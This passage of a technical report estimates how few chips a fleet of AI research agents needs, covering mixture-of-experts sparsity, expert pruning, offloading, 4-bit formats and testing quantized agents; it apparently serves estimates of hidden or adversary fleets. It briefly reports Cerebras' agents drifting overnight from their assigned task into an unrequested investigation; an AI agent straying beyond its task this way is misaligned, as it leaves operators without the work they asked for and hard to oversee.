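where $A$ is the share of experts active for each token. The exponent $x$ grows with the training budget and depends on the size of the experts. For the settings of the pilot model it is about 0.65, which gives a leverage of 7. The constant 0.016 creates a ceiling. Even with a vanishing share of active experts, leverage at that budget could only reach about 14.

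The reference model uses 7 of 385 experts, so $A$ is 1.8%. The same formula then gives a leverage of about 8 for a training budget of $10^{22}$ operations (counting one pass per token, as the formula does) and about 13 for $10^{24}$. The larger budget is closer to reality, since a model with 49 billion active parameters passes it after roughly 10 trillion training tokens. With leverage in this range, an equally good dense model would have between 400 and 660 billion weights. This is a long extrapolation, as the experiments behind the formula stop at $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, but 8 to 13 is still a much better starting point than 33.

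By the same numbers, a sparse model needs more chips than a dense one when the fleet is small. At 4 bits, a dense model of 400 billion weights would fit on three H100s and one of 660 billion on five, compared with ten for the sparse reference model. Three chips would also have enough arithmetic to run the 400-billion model at 30 tokens a second for each of 100 agents with short contexts. That model would need ten H100s only at about 600 agents, assuming that chips sustain 70% of their peak arithmetic. Above that, the sparse model saves chips. Long contexts raise this threshold, because each agent's context memory takes up the same space in either model if the attention design is the same.

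Someone planning a small fleet, though, can use the dense equivalent only if somebody has trained it. Efficiency leverage applies to training too, so training that dense model would have taken 8 times as much computing as training the sparse one. This is a large part of why developers build big models with sparse experts.

Researchers have disagreed about whether sparse models keep their advantage at scale. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it shrinks beyond a certain model size. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the fixed training set used in the 2022 study. A sparse model learns more slowly at first and does best with more data and fewer active parameters, so a fixed set leaves it undertrained. When the amount of data grew with the training compute, the advantage grew too.

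*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves a worst-case bound on a sparse model's error. The bound's main terms depend on the active parameters, as they would for a dense model, and having many experts to route between adds a further penalty. The bound therefore does not support a sevenfold leverage. The gain seen in practice has to come from experts specialising on patterns in real data, which the bound does not account for.

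### What sparsity gives up

Models with equal average quality can still differ widely on particular tasks. Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus, a strict version of a programming benchmark, where the dense model scored 35.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0. Both are small models without further training as assistants, so their scores are weak evidence about a trillion-parameter research agent. But equal loss doesn't guarantee that a sparse model will be as good at research as the dense model it replaces.

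Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the costs of sparsity. Their models had between 104 million and 2.7 billion active parameters, and up to 79 billion in total:

$$\text{loss} = a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta} + c\,(1-S)^{-\lambda} + j\,(1-S)^{-\delta} N^{-\gamma} G^{-\eta} + e$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $S$ the fraction of parameters inactive for a given token, and $G$ how finely the designer has split the experts. The first two terms, which are standard for dense models, shrink with more parameters and more data. The third is a *sparsity floor* that remains however large the model or dataset. The fourth is a further penalty that shrinks with larger models and finer experts.

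With the fitted coefficients, the third term rises from 0.18 for a dense model to 0.28 when 97% of the parameters are inactive, as in the reference model. This increase means that the sparse model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. The individual numbers are uncertain because the data determine only combinations of most coefficients, but it is clear enough that a sparser model predicts text less well for a given total size, and so a given memory floor.

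Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, looked for the best active share directly, in 446 experiments at Tencent. Leaving out the details of the experts, their law is

$$\text{loss} = a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta} + c\,N_a^{-\alpha} + h\,(N_a / N) + \epsilon$$

where $N_a$ is the number of active parameters. More active parameters lower the third term and raise the fourth, so there is an optimum. (The fourth term exists because, at a fixed total, a larger active share means fewer and bigger experts, and the model loses the benefit of combining many small ones.) The law puts the optimum at 20–43% for models of 1 trillion down to 20 billion parameters, with larger models at the sparse end. If the designer stops when another 1% of active parameters no longer improves the loss by much, the best share is 5–9%. This second range depends on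 where Zhao and colleagues set the threshold.

The reference model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is at 3%, below both ranges. It otherwise matches the recommendations closely, with seven active experts per layer, one of them shared. The law's optimum is about seven, of which one or two are shared. Zhao and colleagues checked their law only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, so the numbers for trillion-parameter models are a guess.

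These results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that loss kept falling as models got sparser, down to the lowest active share they tried (0.8%). But the two groups held different things constant. Tian and colleagues fixed the arithmetic per token and added experts, so their sparser models took up more memory. Zhao and colleagues fixed the model's total size and varied how much of it was active. Tian and colleagues' result matters more for a large fleet limited by throughput. Zhao and colleagues' result matters more for a small fleet at its memory floor, which has spare arithmetic capacity and could run a model with a larger active share without more chips.

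Even for large fleets, each operation in a very sparse model takes longer. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that, on 512 B200s, their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their least sparse one, and that splitting the experts most finely increased the time by a factor of 2.66. The sparsest model had the lowest predicted loss for a fixed number of operations, but on a fixed cluster (four servers for five days), a less sparse model had the lowest, by 0.031. These numbers are for training. If serving carried a similar 1.7-fold penalty, the reference model's eightfold saving would shrink to about fivefold.

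The amount of new training text also matters, because developers who don't have enough of it increasingly train models on the same text several times. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters (80 million to 1 billion) and varied how often the data repeated. The sparse models got noticeably worse from 4 repetitions, and the dense ones from 8. The sparse models still performed better than the dense ones at up to 16 repetitions, but worse at 32. The harm from repetition grew with total parameters rather than active ones.

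The proposed explanation is that the router's assignment of tokens to experts becomes fixed early in training. Each expert then trains repeatedly on the same small set of tokens and memorises it.

This could matter for research agents, since they depend on code and scientific papers, which are scarcer than web text. Jha and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on code alone and on papers alone. Mixing the repeated data into fresh web text reduced the damage for papers but not for code. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, also helped. With strong enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the missing fresh data. The largest model they tested had 8.5 billion total parameters, and nobody has shown how much of the effect remains in a model 200 times larger.

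### How sparse open models are

Total and active parameters vary widely among open models. The last column counts only the weights at 4 bits, on H100s with 80 GB:

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Sparsity ratio | H100s for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 11 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 | at most 4.8 | at least 25 | 1 |
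| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The lower three models are from 2025. The names of Alibaba's two Qwen3 models include their total and active parameter counts. The figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes from Zhao and colleagues, who report that it and Kimi K2 activate at most 4% of their parameters. They say such low shares are a way to cut training and serving costs.

In the table, a model's sparsity ratio is largely unrelated to the minimum memory it needs. Gpt-oss-120b is almost as sparse as DeepSeek V4 Pro but fits on one chip, leaving 20 GB for contexts. Among newer models, MiniMax M3, with 432 billion total parameters, would need three H100s at 4 bits, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need 18. For someone who wants to run a handful of agents on few chips, total parameter count is a better first guide than sparsity.

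### Deleting experts

One way to try to keep a large model's quality on fewer chips is **expert pruning**, which permanently removes the experts that seem to matter least and leaves the router to choose among the rest. Cerebras has a method for this called REAP.

Cerebras used REAP pruning and 4-bit weights to compress a model from 717 GB to 92 GB, a factor of 7.8. Going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 4, so pruning must have removed about half of the weights. The model is probably GLM-4.7, an open model discussed in the same post. Cerebras describes the result as part of an attempt to shrink Kimi K2.5, but that model takes up about 2.5 TB at 16 bits. The pruned GLM-4.7 fits on a single H200 with its full context, at a tenth of the cost of the four B300s that the original needs.

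Halving the reference model's experts would similarly cut its weights to about 410 GB, which would fit on six H100s instead of ten. The loss in quality is unclear, because Cerebras reports that the compression worked but gives no accuracy for the 92 GB model. Pruning is also likely to reduce quality more on some tasks than others. Experts that rarely fire on general text may matter in a narrow research field, so anyone who prunes a model for research should choose which experts to keep by running it on research tasks.

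Cerebras then had AI agents try to go further and run Kimi K2.5 on eight RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 192 GB of memory in total. The 16-bit model needs about 13 times that much. Success would have cut the cost of the GPUs from roughly $300,000 to $8,000. The agents, which ran on three OpenAI models, aimed to use only 20% of Kimi K2.5's memory by loading and unloading experts as needed. The best of their 19 main experiments retained 38% of the original accuracy.

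The agents also drifted away from the task. Overnight they began investigating how few experts the model needs to keep at least 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by masking experts, which takes them out of use but leaves them in memory, so it made the model less capable without freeing any memory. They concluded that about 37% of the experts cover 95% of use cases. Even if that is right, the model still wouldn't have fit on the eight cards. At 4 bits the whole model takes up about 625 GB, and 37% of that is 231 GB, more than the cards have.

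### Keeping experts in cheaper memory

The other way to reduce the minimum number of chips is to keep all the experts but store the less-used ones in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower, and fetch them when a token needs them. In Cerebras' system, switching from one set of loaded experts to another took 0.151 seconds. That is fast enough to do once per task, but an agent running at 30 tokens a second generates one every 0.033 seconds, so switching for every token would slow it to about five tokens a second.

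Each expert in the reference model takes up 33 MB at 4 bits, so the routed experts for one token add up to about 12 GB. If the link to ordinary memory carries 50 GB/s, fetching all of them would take 0.24 seconds, which limits a single agent to about four tokens a second. If the model's routing is as uneven as the pattern Cerebras measured, keeping the most popular 7.6% of experts on the chips would halve the fetching and allow about eight tokens a second. The weights on the chips would then take up about 85 GB, so two H100s would be enough.

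Offloading is too slow for 32 agents. Their tokens use different experts, so each pass has to fetch about 170 GB, which takes more than three seconds on one link. Each agent would get roughly one token every three seconds. Offloading can therefore cut the chips needed for a single agent to two, but it can't do the same for a fleet, and the single agent runs several times slower than the baseline of 30 tokens a second.

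## Lower-precision weights: choosing a format and counting the saving

Quantization keeps all the weights on the chips, unlike pruning and offloading, and an operator can often apply it to a finished model without a training run. But the developers of several leading open models have already quantized them, so the remaining saving depends on the format a model comes in.

### Rounding five weights

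Suppose a model contains the weights −0.30, −0.12, 0.04, 0.21 and 0.45, each in 16 bits. A 4-bit code can distinguish only 16 levels. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, works like this:

1. Spread the 16 levels evenly from the smallest weight to the largest. The range is 0.75 and there are 15 gaps, so each gap is 0.05 wide. This width is the *scale*.
2. Subtract the smallest weight from each weight, divide by the scale and round. The results 0, 3.6, 6.8, 10.2 and 15 become the codes 0, 4, 7, 10 and 15.
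3. Store the five codes in 4 bits each, and store the scale and the smallest weight once for the whole group.
4. To use the weights, multiply each code by the scale and add the smallest weight. This gives −0.30, −0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45.

The largest error is 0.02, and no error can exceed half the scale. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, write the method for $b$ bits as

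$$\text{code} = \text{round}\left(\frac{x - \min(x)}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max(x) - \min(x)}{2^b - 1}$$

Removing one bit roughly doubles the scale, and so the possible error. With 2 bits the scale is 0.25, and −0.12 and 0.04 both become −0.05.

One unusually large weight can do similar damage. If the group also contained a weight of 3.00, the 4-bit scale would grow to 0.22, and 0.04 and 0.21 would both be rounded to 0.14. The better formats therefore give each small block of weights its own scale. The problem is worse for **activations**, the numbers the model computes afresh for each token and multiplies by the weights, because some are up to 100 times larger than the average.

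### The formats

The last column shows how much memory 1.6 trillion weights, the size of the reference model, would need if all of them were in that format:

| Format | Bits per weight, with scales | How it scales the weights | 1.6 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | No scale needed | 3,200 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | One scale for a long row of weights | 1,600 GB |
| INT4 | about 4.1 | One scale per group, for example of 128 | 825 GB |
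| MXFP4 | 4.25 | One power of two per 32 weights | 850 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | One 8-bit scale per 16 weights, and one for the whole matrix | 900 GB |
| 2-bit vector formats | 2 or slightly more | One code stands for several weights, looked up in a table | 400 GB or more |
| Ternary | about 1.6 before scales | Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale | 320 GB or more |

INT4 has evenly spaced levels, like the example above. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use FP4, a floating-point format with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. An FP4 value can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. The steps are finer near zero, where most weights lie. To restore a weight, the chip multiplies its FP4 value by its block's scale.

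For the five weights above, the ideal FP4 scale is 0.45 / 6 = 0.075. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, so its best scale is 0.125, and the largest error is 0.05. NVFP4 can use 0.078, which cuts the largest error to about 0.024. The finer scale seems to matter in practice too. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as one trained in NVFP4.

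### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization takes a finished model and looks for the codes that do the least harm. Two common methods go beyond round-to-nearest, and both use sample text to see which weights matter:

- **GPTQ** rounds some of the weights, then adjusts the ones that it hasn't yet rounded to cancel the error.
- **AWQ** enlarges the weights that meet the largest activations before rounding them, so they lose less precision.

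Kurtić and colleagues compared GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits on chat and programming tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.7 before quantization, 52.3 after GPTQ and 49.4 after AWQ. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 73.1 both before quantization and after GPTQ, and 72.3 after AWQ. Earlier studies had favoured AWQ or found a tie. Kurtić and colleagues attribute their different result to better sample text, a better way of setting the range of each group, and tests closer to real use.

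Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights during training. Each step computes its answer with the rounded weights but updates an unrounded copy, so the model learns to work with rounded weights. DeepSeek trained the reference model's experts this way, and Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI did the same for the experts of gpt-oss, which hold over 90% of its parameters. These models' published scores already reflect any quality lost by using 4-bit experts.

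Chip buyers can apply post-training quantization to any open model, while quantization-aware training needs at least a partial training run. Post-training quantization can lose little accuracy. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting DeepSeek R1 from FP8 to NVFP4 after training lowered scores by 1% or less on key tests and raised one mathematics score. NVIDIA sells the chips that run the format, and these tests were question-and-answer benchmarks, not long agent runs.

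### Weight memory falls, but context memory doesn't

The 800 GB used so far for the reference model assumes a flat 4 bits per weight. The real figure is higher because blocks of weights need scales and some parts of the model remain in FP8. Huang and colleagues say the experts use NVFP4's 16-weight blocks. At 4.5 bits per weight, including the scales, the 1.55 trillion expert weights take about 870 GB, and the other 50 billion weights take 50 GB in FP8. The total of about 920 GB would need 12 H100s, compared with ten at a flat 4 bits.

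Chips come in whole numbers, and serving software often splits a model over two, four or eight of them, so the saving in chips can be larger or smaller than the saving in bytes. GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, is slightly too large in FP8 for four B200s, which hold 720 GB together. In NVFP4 it takes up about 420 GB and runs on four. vLLM (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs four GB300 GPUs in FP8 and two in FP4.

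Context memory is stored at its own precision, separate from that of the weights. For instance, NVIDIA's *GLM-5 NVFP4* recipe combines NVFP4 weights with FP8 context memory. When contexts are long, quantizing only the weights can therefore save quite little. In the earlier example of a dense 70-billion-parameter model and ten agents with 70,000 tokens of context each, every step reads 70 GB of weights at 8 bits and 229 GB of context memory at 16 bits. Cutting the weights to 4 bits would save 35 GB per step, or 12% of the data read, while cutting the context memory to 8 bits would save 115 GB.

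An operator with long-running agents should therefore consider the context memory first. Huang and colleagues cite NVIDIA tests in which NVFP4 context memory took up to 50% less space than FP8 and reduced accuracy by less than 1%, as well as a method that uses about 3 bits per value. Compressing the context memory is only worthwhile if the chip can convert it back quickly, because it must convert the whole context for every token it generates. Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300, can do the conversion in hardware for NVFP4.

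### Which chips calculate in 4 bits

A chip can store weights in any format, but it multiplies them only in the formats its circuits support. NVIDIA's data sheets for the H100 and H200 list nothing below 8 bits. Dense rates, in trillions of operations per second, are:

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

The GB300 reaches 15,000 teraFLOPS in FP4. An H100 has to expand 4-bit weights, usually to 16 bits, before it multiplies, so they reduce the time it spends reading but not the time it spends on arithmetic. Even on a Blackwell chip, the multiplication speeds up only if both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits.

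Kurtić and colleagues measured the consequences on older chips. They took the three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of dense open models from Meta, and compared BF16 with three shorter formats: FP8 and INT8, which shorten both weights and activations, and INT4 for the weights with activations left at 16 bits. They ran seven kinds of task, such as code completion and summarisation, on three types of Nvidia GPU. The H100 results, relative to BF16, were:

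| Model | Format | One request at a time: queries per dollar | Many requests at once: throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | FP8 | 1.84 times | 1.77 times |
| 70 billion | INT4 weights | 2.11 times | 1.55 times |
| 405 billion | FP8 | 3.17 times | 3.04 times |
| 405 billion | INT4 weights | 5.15 times | 3.09 times |

With one request at a time, speed depends mostly on how quickly the chips can read the weights, so the smallest weights run fastest. The 405-billion-parameter model also needed only four H100s in INT4, against eight in FP8 and 16 in BF16. With many requests at once, arithmetic speed matters more, and the 70-billion-parameter model ran slower with 4-bit weights than in FP8 because the chip was multiplying in 16 bits. A fleet of agents that keeps its chips busy is closer to this case, shown in the last column. On H100s, going below 8 bits may therefore save memory without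 adding throughput.

The 405-billion-parameter model gained a factor of three from FP8, which has only half the bits of BF16, probably because smaller weights left more memory for contexts. The weights took 810 GB of the 1,280 GB on 16 H100s in BF16 and 405 GB in FP8, so the room for contexts nearly doubled. Kurtić and colleagues also tuned each setup for BF16 and kept it for the other formats, which could have raised or lowered the gains.

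Accuracy held up well over more than 500,000 evaluations. On a set of difficult academic tests, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 in both BF16 and FP8, 47.9 in INT8 and 48.2 with INT4 weights. On the HumanEval+ programming benchmark, 4-bit weights lowered its score by 1.2 points. At 4 bits, models trained to reason step by step kept at least 97% of their average score if they had 7 billion parameters or more, but one with 1.5 billion kept only 93.5%.

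These results depend on careful tuning. Another group had reported a 10-point drop for the 405-billion-parameter model in INT8, which Kurtić and colleagues reduced to 0.7 points. They did not test an agent on a long task, and the Llama models they used are all dense.

### One model on one chip at two precisions

The best public comparison on a chip with 4-bit circuits comes from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*, which includes runs of GLM-5 on B200s in both FP8 and NVFP4. The serving software was the same, the prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the outputs about 1,000. Context memory stayed in FP8 in both cases. The ratios below are calculated from the run tables. Throughput includes input tokens:

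| Sessions per chip | FP8, tokens/s per chip | NVFP4, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 417 | 579 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 953 | 1,524 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1,619 | 3,037 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 1,947 | 4,116 | 2.1 |

(The FP8 runs used eight chips. The NVFP4 runs used four, apart from the first row, which used eight.)

At equal load, 4-bit weights and arithmetic give up to about twice the throughput of 8-bit, in line with halving the bits. The gain is smaller at light loads because coordinating the chips and launching their programs takes a larger share of the time.

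At equal *speed per agent*, the gain is larger. SemiAnalysis found that NVFP4 delivered 2.4 times the throughput per dollar of FP8 at 25 tokens a second per user, and 3.1 times at 84. Since both ran on the same chip, the ratio per chip is the same. This exceeds the ratio of bits, which the formulas in the first section gave as the ceiling. To see why, divide the time for one pass into a fixed part $F$, mainly reading the weights, and a part $c$ for each agent. If every agent is to get a token every $T$ seconds, a chip can serve $(T - F)/c$ agents. Halving both parts changes that to $(2T - F)/c$, so the number of agents grows by a factor of

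$$\frac{2T - F}{T - F} = 2 + \frac{F}{T - F}$$

The gain is 2.3 if fixed work takes up a quarter of the allowed time at 8 bits, and 3 if it takes up half. Faster agents leave less time per token, so fixed work takes up a larger share of it and the gain rises, as it did in the measurements. The number of agents at a set speed can therefore grow by more than the ratio of bits, even though the saving in work per token cannot exceed that ratio.

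However, real agents would probably gain less than 2.4 times because their contexts are long. The formula assumes that the time per agent halves, but rereading context memory in FP8 takes as long as before. The prompts in this test were also far shorter than those in AgentX.

Other comparisons give a wide spread:

- On a B200, a later page, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B200 · Precision comparison*, lists gains from FP8 to FP4 of 2.1 times at 46 tokens a second per user and 2.5 times at 110.
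- For DeepSeek R1 on a B200, the gain is 3.6 times at 73 tokens a second, 2.2 at 136 and 3.8 at 198, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison*.
- For the same model on AMD's MI355X, it ranges from 1.6 to 2.3 times in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · MI355X · Precision Comparison*.

SemiAnalysis uses the best available setup for each precision, so these figures combine the effects of precision and software. An extreme case is the reference model on the MI355X, which delivers 851 tokens a second per chip at FP4 and 20 at FP8 in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · MI355X · Precision Comparison*. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* index of articles, the FP8 figure matches the chip's first working run of this model, before 26 days of software work raised its peak to 2,256. The 42-fold gap therefore does not measure the saving from quantization.

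A sensible central estimate is that going from FP8 to FP4 on Blackwell chips cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 2. The factor is perhaps 1.5 for lightly loaded chips or long contexts, and 2.5 for fast agents with short contexts.

### Same bits, different format

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI releases its open models Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 in INT4. A B200 can run them in that format or after conversion to NVFP4. The weights are about the same size in both formats, but SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports throughput per chip 2.45 to 2.74 times higher in NVFP4.

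SemiAnalysis credits this mainly to the 4-bit circuits, which can't use INT4 weights directly, but other factors must have contributed. In INT4, the B200 was 1.70 times as fast as the H200, almost exactly the ratio of their memory speeds. This suggests that the main limit was reading the weights from memory, which faster arithmetic alone would not fix. The NVFP4 runs also used four chips instead of eight for most loads, which reduces the traffic between chips, and they probably had better-tuned software.

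Someone estimating a hidden fleet's capacity therefore needs to know the format and the chip, as well as the number of bits. H200s can't get this gain. In the GLM-5 test, an H200 in FP8 handled 852 tokens a second at about 25 tokens a second per user, and a B200 in NVFP4 handled 3,740 at about 27.

### How much is left to save

Converting a model to 4 bits only saves memory if it isn't there already. These are the formats in which developers publish some of the open models discussed so far:

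| Model | Published format | Weight memory saved by moving to NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | BF16 | about 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | FP8 | about 1.8 times |
| GLM-5 | FP8 | about 1.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | INT4 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 experts | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4-bit experts, the rest in FP8 | almost none |

Models released in higher-precision formats have often already been converted to 4 bits. NVIDIA, for example, lists ready-made NVFP4 versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and others. Even an operator with modest skills can start with 4-bit weights, so an estimate of a capable adversary's fleet should assume them.

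Going from 4 bits to 2 can at most halve the weight memory, and the reference model would save less. If 2-bit experts kept NVFP4's block scales, they would take 2.5 bits per weight, or about 485 GB, and the parts in FP8 would add 50 GB. The model would shrink from about 920 GB to 535 GB, a factor of 1.7, and fit on seven H100s instead of 12. Ternary experts with the same scales would bring it to about 450 GB, or six H100s, but ternary weights generally need a model trained for them from the start, and nobody has published one of this size.

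Using 2-bit weights would increase throughput by less than it reduced memory use. FP4 is the lowest-precision format that NVIDIA lists for Blackwell, so a chip would have to expand 2-bit weights before multiplying them. Kurtić and colleagues add that the vector formats, which are the most accurate way to get near 2 bits, run inefficiently with more than one request at a time. These formats could help someone fit a single agent on as few chips as possible, but they would do little for a fleet that serves many agents per chip.

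## Testing quantized agents for lost quality

Halving the bits per weight saves chips only if the agent still finishes its work. Most of the accuracy tests cited so far graded single answers to single questions, and a carefully made 4-bit version usually lost a point or two on them. Agents are a harder case, because each call builds on the earlier ones and a mistake stays in the context for every later step.

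### Small losses over 150 calls

In DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software-engineering tasks, an agent makes about 150 tool calls per task on average and works with a median context of 92,000 tokens, according to Kim (2026), in *NariQ*. Suppose each of those calls has the same chance $u$ of a mistake that ruins the task. The chance of finishing after $n$ calls is then

$$(1-u)^n$$

If $u$ is 0.5%, the agent finishes 47% of its 150-call tasks. If $u$ is 1%, it finishes 22%. At the same two rates, it would finish 95% and 90% of ten-call tasks.

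Agents repair many of their mistakes, since a failed call usually returns an error message and the model can try again. If $e$ is the share of calls that go wrong and $r$ the share of those mistakes that the agent repairs, then $u = e(1-r)$:

| Calls that go wrong | Mistakes repaired | Success over 10 calls | Success over 150 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 90% | 22% |
| 2% | none | 82% | 5% |
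| 1% | 90% | 99% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 74% |

The last two rows show that if quantization doubles the mistakes and the agent repairs nine in ten, its success rate falls by one percentage point on short tasks and 12 points on long ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a tester would need about 170 tasks per version for the 12-point drop and about 2,400 for the one-point drop.

Agents probably repair a smaller share of their mistakes in research than in coding. A call to a missing function fails at once with an error message, but a bug that makes an experiment report the wrong accuracy produces no message, and the agent may base its next hundred calls on the wrong number.

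In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) compressed 15 open models and tested them on 12 agentic tasks. The results fit this arithmetic. At 4 bits the models lost 1–3% on tool use and workflow planning, but 10–15% on tasks that required acting through a whole episode, such as text games and simulated science experiments. This is weak evidence about a fleet of research agents, since the episode tests covered only 270 environments and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues also tuned the rounding on 128 text samples of 512 tokens each, which are very different from an agent's context.

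### Running a fair comparison

A test of a quantized agent has to separate the effect of precision from everything else that moves the score. That takes five precautions:

1. Run both versions in the same harness, the program that wraps the model in a loop with tools. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard* lists Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. At full precision it solved 94.0% in OpenCode, 86.8% in Claude Code and 63.2% in Pi. In FP8 it solved 93.6%, 82.2% and 66.0%. Changing the harness moved the score by up to 31 points, and changing the precision moved it by less than 5, in either direction.

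2. Keep the tasks, time limits, sampling settings and precision of the context memory the same, and watch the servers. In Claude Code, Red Hat's FP8 runs took 1,659 seconds per task against 1,193 at full precision, although FP8 should be faster. Their execution-error rate was 14.6%, against 2.4%. A server problem could therefore explain the 4.6-point drop in that harness.

3. Run each task several times. When Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, repeated a set of 456 runs without changing anything, the average score moved by about 1.5 points, because a busy server batches requests differently each time and this changes the rounding. Four runs of one hard task also tend to fail together, so they are worth less than four independent results. Jang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals.

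4. Include tasks as long as the real work. For research agents that means at least 100 calls.

5. Log every tool call and count the failures by type, alongside the final score. This costs almost nothing, since benchmark software normally keeps these logs anyway.

### Equal scores, twice as many wrong calls

Jang and colleagues show why the log is necessary. They used τ²-bench, in which the agent works as a customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to look up and change records. They ran each of the 114 telecom tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, so every version of a model went through 456 episodes per domain. They compared BF16, FP8 and INT4 versions of six models from Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen families, in ten pairings of model and domain. The simulated customer always ran at full precision. An episode ends after ten failed tool calls.

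In none of the ten pairings did the 4-bit score differ significantly from the BF16 score. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model on telecom tasks, however, the logs were very different:

| Gemma-4-31B, telecom | BF16 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools outside the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Tool calls per episode | 7.3 | 9.4 |
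| Episodes that ran out of allowed errors | 5 | 46 |
| Recovery rate after a failed call | 55% | 55% |

The agent has no access to the tools it wrongly called, but 23 of the 24 names belong to real tools that the customer can use on their own phone, for example to switch off airplane mode. The 4-bit model kept trying to operate the phone itself instead of asking the customer to do it. The BF16 model made the same mistake half as often. Only 3 of the 4-bit model's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the BF16 model had never wrongly called.

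Jang and colleagues explain this by how a model picks its next token. The model scores every candidate. If the right token leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, rounding the weights adds a small random error $\eta$ and changes the margin to $m + \eta$. A wide margin stays positive, but a narrow one can turn negative, and then the model picks the runner-up, which is the mistake it was already prone to. Quantization should therefore produce more of a model's usual mistakes and very few new ones, which matches the pattern in the logs. The logs are indirect evidence for this explanation because they don't include token probabilities.

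The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows so many failed calls. Jang and colleagues recounted the episodes under stricter limits, treating any episode with more than $K$ failed calls as lost. The 4-bit model trailed by 1.3 points at $K = 10$, 7.5 points at $K = 5$ and 16.7 points at $K = 2$. The gap grew only in this pairing. The recount used existing logs, and a model might behave differently if rerun under a stricter limit.

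A research agent can usually retry a failed command too, but retrying is less practical when the action uses up something scarce. A badly configured training run that occupies 100 chips for a day is only one failed call, but repeating it nine times would use another 900 chip-days.

Several of the other results help with predicting which models are at risk:

- At 8 bits the wrong calls didn't increase. Gemma-4-31B made 17.0% of its calls to tools outside its list in FP8, slightly fewer than in BF16.
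- Models that rarely make the mistake have little to amplify. Qwen-3.6-27B went from 0.38% at BF16 to 0.47% at INT4, which is within the noise.
- A high error rate at full precision is a warning but doesn't settle the matter. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma-4 started at 19.3%, like its dense sibling, and rose only to 23.1%, which was not a significant change.
- The damage didn't build up as the conversation grew. The 4-bit model's rate of wrong calls was 1.3 to 2.0 times the BF16 rate at every stage of an episode. This supports the assumption of a constant error rate per call, at least for episodes this short.

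The damage was also easy to fix. Jang and colleagues added a check that catches an invalid call before it runs and asks the model to correct it, up to three times. The 4-bit model's wrong calls fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and its score rose to 71.3%, compared with 68.9% for the BF16 model with the same check. Serving software can also restrict the tool name to the valid list, which prevents the mistake. A competent operator would use one of these fixes, so an estimate of a capable fleet shouldn't assume heavy losses from invalid calls. Neither fix catches valid calls based on bad reasoning.

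### Four-bit coding agents

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar comparison on programming-competition problems. The agent writes a Python program, tests it with a tool that executes code, reads the output and revises, with a limit of about five tool calls per problem. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and Devstral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, on 115 problems with three random seeds, which makes 345 attempts per version. These are the numbers solved:

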